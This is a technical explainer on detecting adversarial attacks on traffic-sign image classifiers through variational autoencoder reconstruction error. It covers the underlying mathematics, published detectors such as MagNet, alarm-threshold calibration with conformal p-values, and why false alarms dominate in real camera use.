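# Detecting attacked images by variational autoencoder reconstruction error, and the problem of false alarms

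## Background: attacked images, unusual images and how a VAE rebuilds a picture

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. To detect tampered images, engineers can train a VAE on clean images only, pass each new image through it, and raise an alarm when the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. That difference, expressed as a single number, is the reconstruction error. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no examples of attacks, since nobody knows in advance what the next attack will look like. False alarms are a persistent problem, because the VAE can also rebuild an untouched image badly if its training data contained few similar images.

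### Two ways to make a camera misread a sign

Many cars use a camera behind the windscreen to read road signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found direct evidence of such systems in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. In the simplest design, software crops the sign out of the camera frame, resizes the crop and passes it to a classifier, a network that outputs a class such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". Researchers often train these classifiers on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) describes as 51,840 images in 43 classes. The images show signs in varying light, at sizes from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels.

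An attacker can make a classifier misread a stop sign by changing the sign itself or the picture of it. The change to the picture is called an adversarial perturbation, a small digital change computed to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such perturbations by searching for the changes that most increased the network's prediction error, and people could hardly see them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the perturbations as small but deliberately worst-case, and noted that the network often gives its wrong answer with high confidence.

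Let f be the classifier, x the original picture and y its true class. The attacker looks for a picture x′ such that the distance ‖x − x′‖ is small and f(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, x′ must also satisfy f(x′) = y\*, where y\* is a wrong class the attacker chooses. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classes both as evasion attacks, which are attacks on a trained model that is in use.

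Attacking a real sign is harder than attacking a digital image of one. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a classifier label it as a speed limit sign. They list several obstacles to such an attack: the camera's distance and angle keep changing, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker cannot control the background. A change too faint for the camera to pick up is also useless, even if it works on a digital file. Attacks on objects therefore tend to be strong and confined to one patch of the picture, whereas a digital perturbation can be faint and cover all of it.

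Signs also change without any attacker. In *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification*, Mok, de Silva and colleagues (2026) assembled 970 pairs of inspection photographs from the records of National Highways, a British road authority, with labels for defects including dirt, ageing, deformation and vandalism. Vandalism was the rarest label, with 20 cases, against 184 for sign faces that had come loose. Inspection records are a poor guide to what a passing camera will see, but they make it clear that damage to a sign is usually not an attack. The term physical alteration covers every change to the photographed object or scene, whether a person made it to deceive or it came from a cause such as dirt or snow. Attacks can't always be distinguished from other alterations by appearance alone. Eykholt and colleagues, for example, designed their stickers to resemble graffiti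 because people ignore graffiti.

### Four groups of images

We can sort the pictures that reach the classifier by whether anything has altered the sign or the image file and, if so, whether the classifier now gives the wrong answer.

A *clean and ordinary* picture, such as one of an intact stop sign in daylight, has not been tampered with and resembles many in the training set. A *clean but unusual* picture is also free of tampering but differs from most of the training images, because either the sign or its surroundings may be rare there. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that LISA, a dataset of American signs, holds 1,821 images of stop signs and only 2 of 55 mph speed limit signs. Surroundings vary between datasets because most sign collections cover a single country. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*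 (2021) mentions a Russian collection photographed entirely in winter. A clean picture from that collection would be unusual for a VAE trained only on German roads in summer. Whether a picture is unusual therefore depends on the training set, and the same picture can stop being unusual when that set grows.

The remaining pictures are *altered without changing the answer*, such as a muddy stop sign that the classifier still reads as a stop sign, or *altered so that the answer is wrong*. Which label fits depends on the classifier. Wang and colleagues tried published sticker attacks, meant to hide signs from recognition systems, on four commercial car models, and 28 of their 30 combinations of sign, attack method, source model and car had no effect. A sticker that fools a laboratory network may therefore not fool a car. A VAE that works only from the picture produces the same reconstruction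 error whether or not the classifier is fooled.

Mud on a road sign can make a classifier misread it, just as an attacker's sticker can. By the usual definition, an alarm on the muddy sign is still a false positive because nobody put the mud there to fool the classifier, even if the warning would have helped the driver.

### Counting alarms

The standard measures compare attacked images with unattacked ones. The detection rate is the share of attacked images that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of unattacked images that do. Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,200 pictures of signs and gets these invented counts:

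| Images | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacked | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Unattacked, clean and ordinary | 15 | 935 | 950 |
| Unattacked, clean but unusual | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The detection rate is 150/200, or 75%. The false-positive rate is (15 + 25)/1,000, or 4%. That figure combines a rate of 1.6% for ordinary pictures with a rate of 50% for unusual ones, so it would rise steeply if the detector were used where unusual pictures were common. A tester also has to decide whether the top row should include attacks that failed to change the classifier's answer. Detection rates from studies that decide this differently are not directly comparable.

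Both rates depend on the alarm threshold, the reconstruction error above which the detector raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) allows detectors to be compared without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. For example, if three attacked images score 9, 6 and 3 and three clean ones score 5, 2 and 1, the attacked image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

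AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It therefore includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as those at which most clean images are flagged. In the small example, a threshold of 5.5 catches two attacks out of three with no false alarms, and catching the third means accepting a false alarm on one clean image in three. An operator cannot tell from an AUC of 0.89 which of those settings is available.

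### From picture to code and back

Kingma and Welling introduced the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), and Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra independently developed closely related ideas. A VAE consists of an encoder and a decoder, which are trained together.

The encoder compresses the picture into a latent code, a short list of numbers from which the decoder will rebuild it. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and its latent code might have 64. The encoder of a VAE outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each of those 64 numbers, whereas an ordinary autoencoder computes the numbers directly. Each mean and variance together describe a bell curve of plausible values.

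Next comes a random draw. For each position in the code, the program draws a noise value ε from a standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) and computes

z = μ + σ · ε

If the mean μ is 1.2, the standard deviation σ is 0.3 and the noise ε is −0.5, that entry of the code is 1.2 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 1.05. Because the randomness comes only from ε, which is drawn outside the network, training can calculate how a small change in μ or σ would change the result.

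The decoder then turns the code z into a picture of the original size. It outputs a probability distribution over pixel values, and the centre of that distribution is the rebuilt image. Because the code is drawn at random, running the same photograph through the VAE twice gives slightly different rebuilt images.

### What training rewards

For each training picture x, training adjusts both halves of the network to increase

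L(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first part, the reconstruction term, is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original picture, taken over random draws of the code. If the decoder's distribution is a bell curve of fixed variance s² around each rebuilt pixel, this log-probability equals a constant minus the sum of squared pixel differences divided by 2s². Raising the term therefore means lowering the squared error between the original picture and the rebuilt one.

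The second part is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for this particular picture, and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution, normally the standard bell curve in every position. Kingma and Welling give the penalty in closed form for this case, as a sum over the positions of the code:

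KL = ½ · Σ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² )

A position with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds no penalty, but it also carries no information, because the decoder receives pure noise there whatever the picture was. A position with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 identifies the picture much more precisely and adds a penalty of about 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits). Every detail the encoder passes on adds to the penalty, so training favours a detail only when it improves the copy by more than the penalty it adds.

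With β = 1, this is the original VAE. Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the picture, but computing it would mean adding up contributions from every possible code. The VAE instead maximises L(x), which is never greater than log p(x) and is therefore called the evidence lower bound. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that raising this bound both improves the model of the pictures and brings the encoder's distribution closer to the ideal one.

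Other values of β give up that meaning in exchange for control over the bottleneck, the limit on how much information the code can carry. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, treat the average penalty as an upper bound on the information that passes through the code per picture. A larger β makes that information more expensive, and the copies get worse. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) traces the loss exactly: the average penalty splits into the information that the code holds about the picture and a remainder that concerns only the overall shape of the codes, so a larger β bears down on both. Both papers wanted codes whose entries stand for separate properties of a scene and had no interest in catching attacks, but the bottleneck works the same way in a detector. (The assumed pixel variance s² matters too. Multiplying the objective through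 by 2s² leaves a weight of 2s²β on the penalty, so two detectors with the same β can have quite different bottlenecks.)

Burgess and colleagues tested which information gets through a narrow bottleneck first, using simple white shapes on a black background that varied in position, size, shape and rotation. They sent the true values of these properties through a noisy channel, trained a network to draw the picture from what came out, and raised the channel's capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. At 3.1 nats the network reproduced only the position of a blurry blob. Size was right by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8, at which point the copies were close to the originals. Position came first because drawing a shape in the wrong place makes nearly all its pixels wrong. By the same reasoning, a VAE for road signs should use its capacity for whatever accounts for large pixel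 differences across many training pictures, and should be less likely to encode a detail that is small or that only two pictures in the set share.

### The premise behind the alarm

Using this network as a detector also assumes that a VAE trained on clean images rebuilds only clean images well. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) dispute the general version of this assumption, that anomalies (data unlike the normal training data) are harder to reconstruct and so have a higher error. *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) applies the idea to attacks. According to the paper, the VAE pushes the code of an attacked image towards the codes of normal ones, so the rebuilt image differs from the input.

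The training objective does not guarantee any of this. It covers only clean pictures, so training lowers the error on those, while the error on attacked pictures depends on how the network happens to handle unfamiliar input. The premise also requires attacked pictures to be rebuilt badly and clean pictures to be rebuilt well, even when they are unusual. These requirements conflict because an invisible perturbation may leave a stop sign almost exactly like the ones in the training set, while the first snowfall of the year changes most of the pixels around it.

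## How reconstruction error is computed and why attacked images tend to score higher

### Mean squared error and its variants

Detectors usually score an image by its mean squared error (MSE). For an image x with n pixel values and a rebuilt copy x̂,

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, n is 3,072. If every value in the copy is off by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the MSE is 0.01. It is also 0.01 if 99% of the values are exactly right and the other 1% are off by 1. *VAE outlier detection on CIFAR10*, a worked example from Seldon, the company behind the open-source library Alibi Detect, describes a setting that scores an image on only a chosen percentage of its pixels, those with the largest errors. With that percentage set to 1%, the image with 1% of its values wrong scores 1, and the evenly damaged one still scores 0.01.

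The MSE also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Rescaling pixels from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 doubles every difference and so quadruples the MSE. Published errors are comparable only after conversion to the same scale, which in this report is 0 to 1.

For images that are nearly black and white, some VAEs use binary cross-entropy (BCE) in place of squared error. *UNO* (2025), a paper on making generative models unlearn data, does this for MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits in 28 × 28 greyscale pixels:

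BCE = −Σ [ xⱼ · ln x̂ⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) · ln(1 − x̂ⱼ) ]

A white pixel (x = 1) adds 0.11 if the copy has 0.9 there, and 4.6 if the copy has 0.01. A mid-grey pixel adds at least 0.69 even when the copy is exact, so a picture full of greys scores high however well the VAE rebuilds it. This matters little for digits, whose pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1. For photographs, a detector would have to subtract the lowest score the picture could get. *UNO* switches to squared error for CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face photographs.

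Whichever formula a detector uses, the random draw of the latent code makes the score vary from run to run. A detector can avoid this variation by decoding the mean μ instead of a random draw, or reduce it by drawing several codes and averaging the errors. The example settings in the Alibi Detect documentation use ten draws, which cuts the random variation to about a third. The average squared error equals the error of the average copy plus the variation among the copies, so an image whose copies differ from one another scores higher than one whose copies agree, even if the average copy is equally good.

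### Reconstruction probability

An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, replaced the error with a probability. Their decoder outputs a mean x̂ⱼ and a standard deviation sⱼ for each pixel. The detector draws several codes, computes how probable the original image is under each resulting set of bell curves, and averages the results. A low average raises the alarm. An and Cho describe this average as an estimate of the reconstruction term in the training objective. For one code, the log-probability is

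log p = constant − Σ [ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² / (2sⱼ²) + ln sⱼ ]

Dividing by the variance makes the same error count more where the decoder's bell curve is narrow. For a pixel that is off by 0.2, the squared-error term is 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.2, but 8 if it is 0.05. In a photo of a road sign, an error in the leaves behind the sign might then count for less than the same error on its face. The ln sⱼ term penalises wide curves, which keeps training from widening all of them.

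An and Cho also argued that a probability makes the alarm threshold more objective, since 1% means the same for any data. This is doubtful for continuous pixel values, because a bell curve gives a probability density, which can exceed 1 and changes with the pixel scale. An operator therefore still has to set the threshold from data. Seldon's documentation describes both scores, but its VAE detector supports only the MSE.

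To test the method on MNIST, An and Cho left one digit out of the training data, treated it as the anomaly, and repeated this for all ten digits. The AUC was 0.92 when the missing digit was 0 or 2, but 0.60 for 7, 0.55 for 9 and only 0.14 for 1, which means that a 1 usually scored as more normal than digits from the classes in the training set. An and Cho attribute this to the 1 being a single vertical stroke, which the VAE had already learned to reconstruct from digits such as 4, 7 and 9. The VAE beat an ordinary autoencoder on nine of the ten digits, sometimes only slightly, but the two networks differed in design as well as in how they scored images, so the gain can't be credited to reconstruction probability alone. None of these images was an attack, but the result for 1 is a warning that an image can be unlike anything in the training classes and still be easy to reconstruct.

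### When the perturbation stays in the difference

A perturbation can raise the reconstruction error even if it does not change the reconstruction at all. If the decoder cannot reproduce the perturbation, the perturbation remains in the difference between the image and its reconstruction.

The arithmetic is simplest for a linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder only multiply and add. As Bouman and Heskes explain, a fully trained one gives the same copies as principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. It replaces each image with the nearest point in a flat subspace that fits the training images. Write P for this projection, measure all images from the training average, and the squared error, summed over pixels, is

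‖x − Px‖² = ‖(I − P)x‖²

Now add a perturbation δ. With r = (I − P)x for the residual that was already there, the error becomes

‖(I − P)(x + δ)‖² = ‖r‖² + 2r·δ + ‖(I − P)δ‖²

The part of δ inside the subspace, Pδ, has dropped out. The autoencoder copies that part exactly, so it is invisible to the detector.

Suppose pictures have two pixels, and the two are equal in every training picture. The subspace is then a diagonal line, and P replaces both pixels with their average. Changing (0.6, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.5) leaves the reconstruction at (0.6, 0.6) and gives an error of 0.02. Changing it to (0.7, 0.7) moves the picture just as far, but the reconstruction is exact, so the error is 0. Bouman and Heskes prove that a point with zero error can lie at any distance from the training data.

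The middle term, 2r·δ, can be negative, so tampering can lower the error. For example, the picture (0.62, 0.58) starts with an error of 0.0008, and a perturbation of (−0.02, 0.02) reduces it to zero.

Random noise lies mostly outside the subspace. If the subspace has 64 dimensions and the image has 3,072, on average 64/3,072 of the noise's squared length, about 2%, lies inside the subspace, and the other 98% appears in the residual. However, attackers do not choose perturbations at random, and a perturbation that resembles the ordinary variation among training images would lie largely inside the subspace. This analysis holds only roughly for a VAE, because the images its decoder can produce form a curved surface.

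### When the perturbation changes the copy

With a deep encoder, a small change in the input may shift the latent code a long way, and the decoder then produces a different image. The reconstruction can therefore change more than the attacker changed the input, which never happens when the reconstruction is a projection.

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *DAFAR*, designed a detector around this effect. They trained a decoder to rebuild an image from the features that the classifier's layers extract, so the classifier and the autoencoder share an encoder. A perturbation that shifts those features far enough to change the classifier's prediction also changes the decoder's reconstruction, so an almost invisible change to the image can produce a large reconstruction error.

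The increase in reconstruction error is small when the original image already lies close to the boundary between two classes, because a tiny shift in the features is then enough to change the classifier's output and the reconstruction hardly changes. For such cases, Liu and colleagues feed the reconstructed image back into the classifier, expecting reconstruction to have removed the perturbation.

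Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack*, also shared an encoder between a classifier and a decoder, this time in a VAE. In one example, the perturbation made the classifier read a 0 as a 6, and the decoder drew something like a 6. The reconstruction error rose with the strength of the attack. They trained a second, simple classifier to separate clean from attacked images by this error. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it was right well over 70% of the time at every attack strength, compared with about 50% for guessing. But when the bottleneck's information capacity was set very low, the VAE rebuilt clean pictures badly too, and the error no longer separated the groups well.

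There is less reason to expect such a shift in a separate VAE trained without the classifier. The attacker computes the perturbation to disturb the classifier's features, and the VAE's encoder may compute quite different features. Detection then depends largely on how much of the perturbation remains in the difference between the image and its reconstruction.

### How much a faint perturbation can add

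Attackers in these experiments usually limit how far any pixel value may change. For colour photographs a common limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. If every value changes by the full amount, the copy stays the same, and the change is unrelated to the existing residual, the MSE rises by

(8/255)² ≈ 0.00098

Uniform random noise within the same limit adds only a third of that, about 0.00033, because most of its values fall short of the limit. Experiments on MNIST allow much larger changes. A limit of 0.15 can add at most 0.0225, and Maggipinto and colleagues went up to 0.3, which can add as much as 0.09.

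These amounts need to be compared with the errors of clean images. *Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder* (2023) reports the MSE of a conventional VAE on held-out images from MNIST, CelebA and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. The CelebA figure was on a scale from −1 to 1, so the table divides it by four. The last column is illustrative and assumes that clean scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half their average, and that the attack shifts the whole curve up by the amount shown.

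| Images | Clean MSE | Limit per value | Most it adds | Share of clean MSE | Illustrative AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.0115 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 196% | above 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0161 | 8/255 | 0.00098 | 6% | 0.53 |
| CelebA | 0.0054 | 8/255 | 0.00098 | 18% | 0.60 |

The assumed spread of scores matters as much as the averages. Even a 6% rise would stand out if all clean photographs had nearly the same error, but their scores are likely to vary far more than that because a clear sky is much easier to reconstruct than fur or foliage. Alibi Detect's CIFAR-10 example sets the alarm threshold of an ordinary autoencoder at 0.015. A rise of 0.00098 could push a photograph over that threshold only if its score was already above 0.014.

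A detector that works on digits may therefore not work on colour photographs, and most of the gap comes from the attack. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 VAEs have fairly similar errors on clean images, but the perturbation adds about 23 times as much error on MNIST as on CIFAR-10. Maggipinto and colleagues point out that fooling a digit classifier typically takes a much stronger perturbation than fooling a classifier on a harder task.

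A better autoencoder makes attacked images somewhat easier to detect. The VAE in the table had stopped using some entries of its latent code on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which raised its errors. The best of the other autoencoders in the same comparison had an error of about 0.006 on clean CIFAR-10 images, which the perturbation could raise by up to 16%. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) reports an average error of 0.00051 for an ordinary autoencoder on CIFAR-10. Assuming the same pixel scale, a change of 8/255 could nearly triple that error if none of the change appeared in the reconstruction. But an autoencoder that reproduces fine detail this well may well reproduce much of the perturbation too.

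A perturbation can raise the score by more than this calculation gives if it misleads the encoder or if its sign matches the residual's in every pixel. In the second case, the term 2r·δ could add up to about 0.008 for the CIFAR-10 VAE in the table, eight times the perturbation's own contribution. The same term could also lower the score by a similar amount, which is more useful to an attacker who knows the VAE.

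### MagNet, an early autoencoder detector

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) built an early detector of attacked images from ordinary autoencoders trained only on clean ones. Their reconstruction test measures the difference between an image and its reconstruction in two ways. The L1 norm adds up the absolute differences, and the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, which responds more to a few large differences. They chose each threshold using held-out clean images, allowing false alarms on at most 0.1% of them for MNIST and 0.5% for CIFAR-10.

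If an image raises no alarm, MagNet passes it through an autoencoder again, this time as a "reformer", and the classifier labels the reconstruction instead of the original. The autoencoder for CIFAR-10 has no layer that shrinks the image. Meng and Chen instead added random noise to its training images and trained it to recover the clean versions, so that it would remove a perturbation much as it removes noise.

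Meng and Chen tried ten attack settings on each dataset. MagNet's reported accuracy on MNIST was above 99% for nine of them and 92.0% for the tenth. On CIFAR-10 it ranged from 76.3% to 100%. An attacked image counted as a success if a detector flagged it or if the classifier labelled the reformed copy correctly, so these percentages are not detection rates. In the weakest setting on MNIST, no pixel changed by more than 0.005, which adds at most 0.000025 to the MSE if the copy stays the same. The classifier labelled 96.8% of those images correctly with no defence, so MagNet's 100% there is hardly evidence of detection. The CIFAR-10 results also draw on two tests that compare the classifier's predictions for the image and its copy.

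A more informative experiment used an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which can be adjusted to make the classifier more or less confident in its wrong answer. Greater confidence requires a larger perturbation. Consistent with the size calculation, MagNet's detectors caught more attacked CIFAR-10 images as the confidence rose, while its reformer corrected fewer. At intermediate confidence, some perturbations were too large for the reformer to correct but too small for the detectors to catch, though combined accuracy stayed above 80%.

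MagNet also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. It did less well against later attacks, and *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) notes that it was less effective against perturbations designed around the L1 norm, even when the attacker didn't know about MagNet.

### Measuring the error in a classifier's features

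If a faint perturbation barely affects the pixel error, a detector can compare the image and its reconstruction in another representation, such as frequency. *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection* uses three VAEs, one for pixels and two for frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). One frequency VAE rebuilds the amplitudes and the other the phases. The detector can combine the rebuilt amplitudes with the original phases, the original amplitudes with the rebuilt phases, or both rebuilt parts, and then converts the result back into a picture.

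Next, a classifier processes both the original and the copy. The reconstruction error is the distance between their activations, the numbers that one of the classifier's internal layers outputs. Comparing activations may magnify a faint perturbation, because the attacker designed it to change a classifier's activations and its effect on the pixel average is incidental. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) uses a VAE to reconstruct a network's intermediate features instead of pixels. Its detector combines the squared reconstruction error of those features with a measure of how far the latent code has shifted.

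In the 2023 method, a small neural network uses the reconstruction error to decide whether an image was attacked, so a large error alone does not necessarily raise an alarm. The network is trained on the errors of attacked images, clean images, and clean images with random noise as strong as the attack's perturbation. The noisy images are labeled as unattacked, so the network has to learn to distinguish attacks from random noise. This training requires examples of attacks.

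The paper is mainly about black-box attacks, in which the attacker lacks full access to the protected classifier and computes the perturbation on substitute classifiers. The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10, each averaged over detectors trained on six kinds of attack. The comparison method is the sensitivity inconsistency detector (SID), the strongest of three earlier detectors on average. "Own features" are activations from the protected classifier, and "other features" are activations from a separate network.

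| Attack computed on | SID | Pixel VAE, own features | Pixel VAE, other features | Amplitude VAE, other features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The protected classifier | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| One substitute | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Two substitutes together | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| One substitute trained to resist attacks | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Two such substitutes together | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

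The VAE detectors lose little or no performance when the attacker uses ordinary substitute classifiers. They do much worse when the substitutes have been trained on attacked images, and the pixel VAE that relies on the protected classifier's features does little better than guessing. The high figures at the top of the table come from detectors whose training included attacks computed on the protected classifier, so they don't show how well a threshold on pixel error alone would work.

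The strength of the training attacks also matters. A phase detector trained on perturbations of 8/255 reached an AUC of 0.95 on attacks computed on the protected classifier, but 0.57 on attacks from the two resistant substitutes. Training on perturbations of 2/255 gave AUCs of 0.82 and 0.87, respectively. Training on a mixture of strengths, balanced by whether reconstruction changed the classifier's answer, gave 0.90 and 0.86.

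## Choosing the alarm threshold, and what a small false-positive rate means in use

### The percentile rule

An engineer can set the alarm threshold without any attacked images. The usual method is to run a set of clean images through the VAE, sort their reconstruction errors and use a high percentile as the threshold. With 1,000 images and the 95th percentile, the threshold is the 950th smallest error, and 50 images have larger errors. About 5% of new clean images of the same kind should then raise a false alarm. Meng and Chen set MagNet's reconstruction thresholds this way.

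The images used to set the threshold, known as the calibration set, should not come from the training set. A VAE usually reconstructs its training images better than new ones, so a threshold based on training images would be too low and cause more false alarms than planned.

The 5% false-positive rate applies only to images like those in the calibration set, so the rate will be higher where unusual pictures are more common. The calibration set also can't be used to estimate the detection rate, because it contains no attacked images. Moving the threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile removes four-fifths of the false alarms, but the number of attacks missed at the new threshold depends on the reconstruction errors of attacked images.

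Even when the calibration images are of the right kind, a small set gives an imprecise threshold. If the engineer uses the 95th smallest of 100 errors as the threshold, the true false-positive rate averages 5.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across calibration sets. With the 950th smallest of 1,000 errors, the average is 5.1% and the standard deviation is 0.7 points.

### Conformal p-values

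A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a number between 0 and 1. For n calibration images,

p = (1 + number of calibration errors at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

If 19 of 999 calibration errors are at least as large as the new image's error, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A detector with a planned false-positive rate of 5% raises an alarm when p is 0.05 or less.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) sets out the guarantee behind this formula. If a clean image comes from the same source as the calibration set, the chance that its p-value is at most t is itself at most t, for any t. This holds for any score, so a detector using a badly trained VAE would still keep to its planned false-positive rate, but it would catch few attacks. The chance that an image with a p-value of 0.02 is clean depends on how common attacks are, so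 it is not necessarily 2%.

The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally defines a sequence as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Images drawn independently from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so are images drawn without replacement from one collection. If the images are exchangeable, the new image's error is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors. With 999 calibration images, p is 0.02 or less only if the new error is among the 20 largest of 1,000, which has a 2% chance of happening. The 1 in the numerator counts the new image. Without it, an image with the largest error would get p = 0, and a clean image has a 1 in n + 1 chance of having the largest error.

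Bates and colleagues point out that this guarantee averages over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. An engineer with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms for as long as the detector is in use. Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90% or 99%, but the detector then catches somewhat fewer attacks.

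### When the images change

Distribution shift is a change between the images used to train or calibrate a detector and the images it is used on. If the calibration images show summer roads and the new one shows snow, the new image's reconstruction error is no longer equally likely to take every rank. It will tend to be among the largest, so p will be small even though nobody has attacked the image.

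If clean images change after calibration, the false-positive rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of reconstruction error. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and an alarm is one such event. With a distance of 0.1, a planned 5% rate could become 15%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that also covers gradual drift and correlated data. They note that the bound depends on the distance between the scores, here the reconstruction errors, which can be much smaller than the distance between the data themselves. New images can therefore look quite different without causing extra false alarms, provided the VAE reconstructs them as well as before.

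Barber and colleagues also tested conformal prediction on records of electricity use in Australia. The prediction intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, but over a long stretch of the data, the standard method's intervals contained it far less often. Their remedy gives more weight to recent calibration points. For a road camera, that would require a steady supply of recent pictures that someone has confirmed to be clean.

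Angelopoulos and colleagues describe another remedy, for prediction, that adjusts the threshold as data arrive. The threshold rises slightly after each error and falls slightly after each success, so the long-run error rate approaches its target for any sequence of data. This is risky in an attack detector, which usually can't tell whether an alarm was an error. If it raised the threshold after every alarm, it would hold the total alarm rate at 5% even during a long attack, and most of the attacked images would eventually pass undetected.

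### False alarms per hour

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 images an hour. If all the images are clean, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate will raise about 1,080 false alarms an hour.

Suppose instead that one image in 10,000 is attacked and that the detection rate is 95%. Out of a million images, 100 are attacked and 95 of those raise an alarm. At a 1% false-positive rate, 9,999 of the 999,900 clean images also raise an alarm. There are about 105 false alarms for each true one, so more than 99% of alarms are false.

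Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because even a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still raise 100 false alarms for each true one. For one false alarm per true one, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, and even then the camera would raise about ten false alarms an hour. Calibration would also need at least about 10,500 images. The smallest possible conformal p-value with n calibration images is 1/(n + 1), so with fewer images the detector could not raise any alarm at that level.

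In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that monitors computer systems for break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits how well such detectors work.

These figures count individual frames, but a driver would experience false alarms in bursts, because a sign that the autoencoder reconstructs badly stays in view for many frames. If each burst lasted a full second, 1,080 false alarms would amount to 36 interruptions an hour. That is still far too many for a system that brakes or hands control back to the driver.

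### Pooling evidence over frames

A detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious frames in a row before it raises an alarm. If frames were independent, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag all three frames in a run of three clean ones only one time in a million.

A martingale test is a more flexible version of this idea. It works like a series of fair bets against the claim that the images are clean. The stake starts at 1, and after each frame the program multiplies it by

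f(p) = ε · p^(ε − 1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. For clean images, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and f(p) averages 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, while a p-value of 0.64 multiplies it by about 0.63. Ten p-values of 0.01 in a row bring it to nearly 10 million. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the test runs. An engineer who raises the alarm at 1,000 would thus accept a 0.1% chance of ever having a false alarm.

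This limit depends on the p-values being independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that they are independent if the data are exchangeable, no two scores tie, and each new image joins the calibration set after its test. With a fixed calibration set, the p-values are dependent because they share the same calibration errors. Bates and colleagues calculated the effect of this dependence on Fisher's test, another way to pool p-values. With large samples and three new images per calibration image, a planned 5% chance of a false alarm becomes 20.5%, and it approaches 50% as the ratio of new images to calibration images grows. A road camera with a calibration set of a few thousand images exceeds a ratio of three within minutes.

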